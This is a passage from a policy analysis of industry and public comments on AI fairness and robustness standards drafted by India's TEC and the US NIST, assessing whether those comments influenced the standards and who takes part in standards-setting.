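|---|---|---|
| Simplify the text, with a glossary and examples | Nothing on this | Unknown |
| Explain the metrics with cases from several sectors | Metrics chosen to suit each use, but no worked cases | Unknown |
| Test the draft in telecom with TRAI | No trial | No sign of it |
| Try it on government systems, such as Digi Yatra | No trial | No sign of it |
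| Set up test schemes with financial regulators | No scheme | No sign of it |
| Use explanations of a model's outputs to detect bias | For images, still a proposal in 2025 | Apparently not for images |
| Remove notes that might prejudice the auditor | A risk checklist remains, with no mention of notes | Unknown |
| Disguise personal data during bias testing | Nothing on this | Unknown |
| Consider a label based on the fairness score | A score but no label | No sign of it |

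None of the nine requests can be shown to have been met. Three asked TEC to run trials with other authorities, which it could have done without changing the standard. Nasscom suggested Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition at airports, but it would have been a poor fit because the standard concentrates on tabular data. The income tax system that Nasscom also suggested might have been a better fit.

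One of BSA's requests is more likely to have had an influence. BSA complained that the draft kept mentioning the "AI lifecycle" without explaining it or naming its stages. The later *Enhancements* paper does name stages that the standard covers, from data collection and training to validation and deployment.

That still doesn't show that BSA caused the change. Proving it would require the wording before and after, and some evidence that TEC would not have made the change anyway. The international AI vocabulary had included a life cycle since 2022, so TEC could have taken the idea from there. The paper may also spell out stages that the standard only implies. The best evidence would be a written reply from TEC accepting the comment and explaining why, but none has been found.

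The evidence of influence is even weaker for BSA's 2022 request for a list of the types of bias. The final standard includes such a list, with three types: bias already present in the data, bias from technical choices and bias that emerges in new surroundings. But TEC had asked about types of bias in its own questions before BSA made the request.

The fairness score, by contrast, remained after two rounds of comments. According to Agarwal and Nene, a draft ITU recommendation on conversational AI now lists it as a metric. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) have built Nishpaksh, a software tool that implements the standard. In this case, the official who proposed a formula before the consultation seems to have influenced the criteria more than the associations that objected to it afterwards.

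### Responses to the robustness draft

The consultation on TEC's robustness draft closed on 15 December 2024, according to *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development*. When Nasscom asked its members for their views, it had 20 days to collect them and write a reply.

The clearest public response comes from the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), which warned that the draft might stifle the country's young AI industry. It preferred existing laws to standards it considered overly prescriptive, and wanted self-certification and voluntary standards instead of third-party certification or a single framework for everyone.

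The worry about young companies has some basis. An assessment costing 2 million rupees would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns 20 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns 20 billion. But IAMAI's public summary gives no estimate of the actual cost, and a start-up can decline to follow a voluntary standard.

IAMAI asked for voluntary standards, although the draft was already voluntary. A regulator or a large customer can turn a voluntary standard into a requirement. BSA had raised this concern about the fairness draft, which allowed for the possibility that regulators in some sectors might demand certificates from third-party auditors. If IAMAI had the same concern, it would have done better to ask TEC to state who may require a rating and for which systems.

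IAMAI asked for self-certification, but the early plans that Sumability summarised already included the idea. If the final standard allows it, that alone won't show that IAMAI's request made a difference.

No submission from Nasscom, a university or a consumer group was publicly known by early December 2026, though some of them may still have replied. Trade associations publish their letters partly to show members their work, while a professor who sends TEC corrections has less reason to. Unless TEC publishes the comments, outsiders will mainly see those whose senders had a reason to publish them.

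India's telecom regulator, TRAI, has been more open. Its website carries a filing from the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), which wanted developers to delay AI approaching human intelligence until they could prove it safe. Anyone can read the argument and check whether TRAI acted on it.

### A security company's answers

A response to a US consultation may be an early contribution to the Indian standard. In February 2024, nine months before TEC issued its draft, Govindarajulu and Dash (2024) answered a request for information under a US executive order on AI with *AIShield Information for NIST*. They work for AIShield, a start-up owned by the German engineering company Bosch. Much of their reply concerns robustness in "telecom networks and digital infrastructure", the two areas named in the title of TEC's draft.

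The filing probably reuses answers to questions from TEC. It refers to an approach "explained in B4", but its table of contents has no such section, so the reference may come from a numbered questionnaire. AIShield also reports that it contributed to working groups of India's Department of Telecommunications. The questions the filing answers cover risks, metrics and the role of government, much like the topics that Sumability listed for TEC's first report. We would need a copy of TEC's questions to confirm the link.

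AIShield had a commercial interest in the answers because it sells software that looks for weaknesses in AI models and protects them in use. In its filing, the company recommends a thorough evaluation before launch and continuous monitoring afterwards, then presents its own products for both. It also calls for a "security-centered" approach, with metrics for four kinds of attack: copying a model, fooling it with altered inputs, poisoning its data, and slowing it down with inputs that take a long time to process. An operator that adopted only these metrics would miss failures that don't involve an attacker, such as a counter that arrives in the wrong unit.

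The advice can still be sound. Slow responses matter in a telecom network, and people who think mainly about accuracy could easily leave them off a list. AIShield also proposes measuring drift and ordinary performance. TEC could reasonably have used such a reply for ideas about attacks and asked network operators which failures they see most often.

### Comments on NIST's testing outline

In 2025, NIST asked for comments on the outline of a zero draft about testing and evaluating AI. TechNet (2025), an association of American technology executives, objected that the outline put most specific methods in an appendix, including adversarial evaluation, the deliberate search for failures. TechNet wanted adversarial evaluation covered in the main text and treated as a core rather than optional step for high-risk systems.

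The position in the document matters because a company could follow the main text and ignore the appendix. In one of TechNet's examples, software learns which simulated conditions make an autonomous system fail, while the system learns to cope with them. For a fault detector, a similar program could learn which counters to blank out and when. It would probably find weaknesses that testing with random gaps would miss, though some of these might never show up in a real network.

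TechNet also proposed:

- continuous monitoring after launch, with further tests when important measurements change
- checks on outside data, models and software before a company builds on them
- a library of mathematically defined metrics from which organisations could choose
- a scale for the severity of flaws, modelled on one that security engineers already use

These requests are more demanding than those of the Indian associations. TechNet even argues that saying a model should be "robust" is insufficient without a way to quantify it. But each organisation would choose its own metrics from the library, so TechNet's members would keep a good deal of freedom, and buyers might still be unable to compare two suppliers.

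The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent its comments on the same day, 12 September. All eight of its recommendations also appear in TechNet's letter, and both letters use the unusual phrase "persona-based" red teaming, in which testers act as particular kinds of user or attacker. TechNet adds the metrics library and a section on automated testing. The two associations may have worked together or drawn on the same member company, so NIST should not count their letters as two independent opinions.

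Industry was more cautious about disclosure. BSA asked NIST to protect sensitive proprietary information and set different tiers of documentation in another zero draft, on documenting datasets and models. Companies may welcome a standard that recommends more tests but resist one that makes them reveal more about their products.

As of early December 2026, we know of no full draft of the testing standard and no reply to these comments. If NIST moves adversarial evaluation into the main text, its explanation will be better evidence of why it did so than the timing, because at least two associations asked for the change and NIST's staff had already included the method.

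### Who takes part, and whose comments count

Supporters of consultation argue that outsiders notice mistakes and omissions that drafters miss, and the comments support this. BSA found a key term that wasn't explained, Nasscom asked for examples that would help smaller companies use the standard, and TechNet noticed that a company could overlook an important kind of test. Companies also know which tests are practical, because their engineers run them.

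Critics reply that well-funded firms have more opportunities to shape the text. Taking part requires time. Besides the five-day meeting in London, the European committee held a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 on its standards for bias and data. People could join both online, which avoided travel costs but still took up working days. A large company can assign an employee to this, whereas a small consumer group might have to give up most of its other work. Companies can also share the work through associations such as BSA, which operates in more than 30 countries.

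Some choices in a robustness standard, such as how many missed faults are acceptable in a network that carries emergency calls, also depend on values. These choices matter a great deal to callers, but hardly any of them will read a draft telecom standard.

Figures on participation are incomplete. According to ETUC, a trade union confederation, the European AI committee surveyed its members and observers in spring 2025 and received responses from 146 of the 195 eligible people, or 75%. ETUC warns that the sample may not be representative. If, for example, 60% of those who replied worked for companies, the share among all 195 could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. The survey also excludes people who never joined because they lacked the money or had not heard of the committee. A task group on inclusiveness is trying to reach them, and ETUC runs the group's newsletter.

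Membership doesn't guarantee attendance, so counting seats can overstate a member's part in meetings. The Bureau of Indian Standards recorded who attended three meetings of India's mirror committee for AI in 2024. ABB India, part of a large engineering group, attended one. The government's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics attended all three, as did the chairman, from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

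There is therefore stronger evidence that money buys access than that it changes the criteria. TEC, for example, kept its fairness score even though BSA opposed it twice. But this is only one standard, and companies may have more success changing details such as thresholds and exemptions, where changes are harder to notice and can be worth more to them.

Standards bodies could make influence easier to trace by publishing each comment with the sender's name, the drafters' decision and the reason for it. They could also test important changes before adopting them. For example, before raising a permitted loss from 0.20 to 0.40, the drafters could test ten real detectors against both limits and publish how many more would pass. If the only additional detector to pass came from the company that had asked for the change, the drafters would have a good reason to re-examine its argument.
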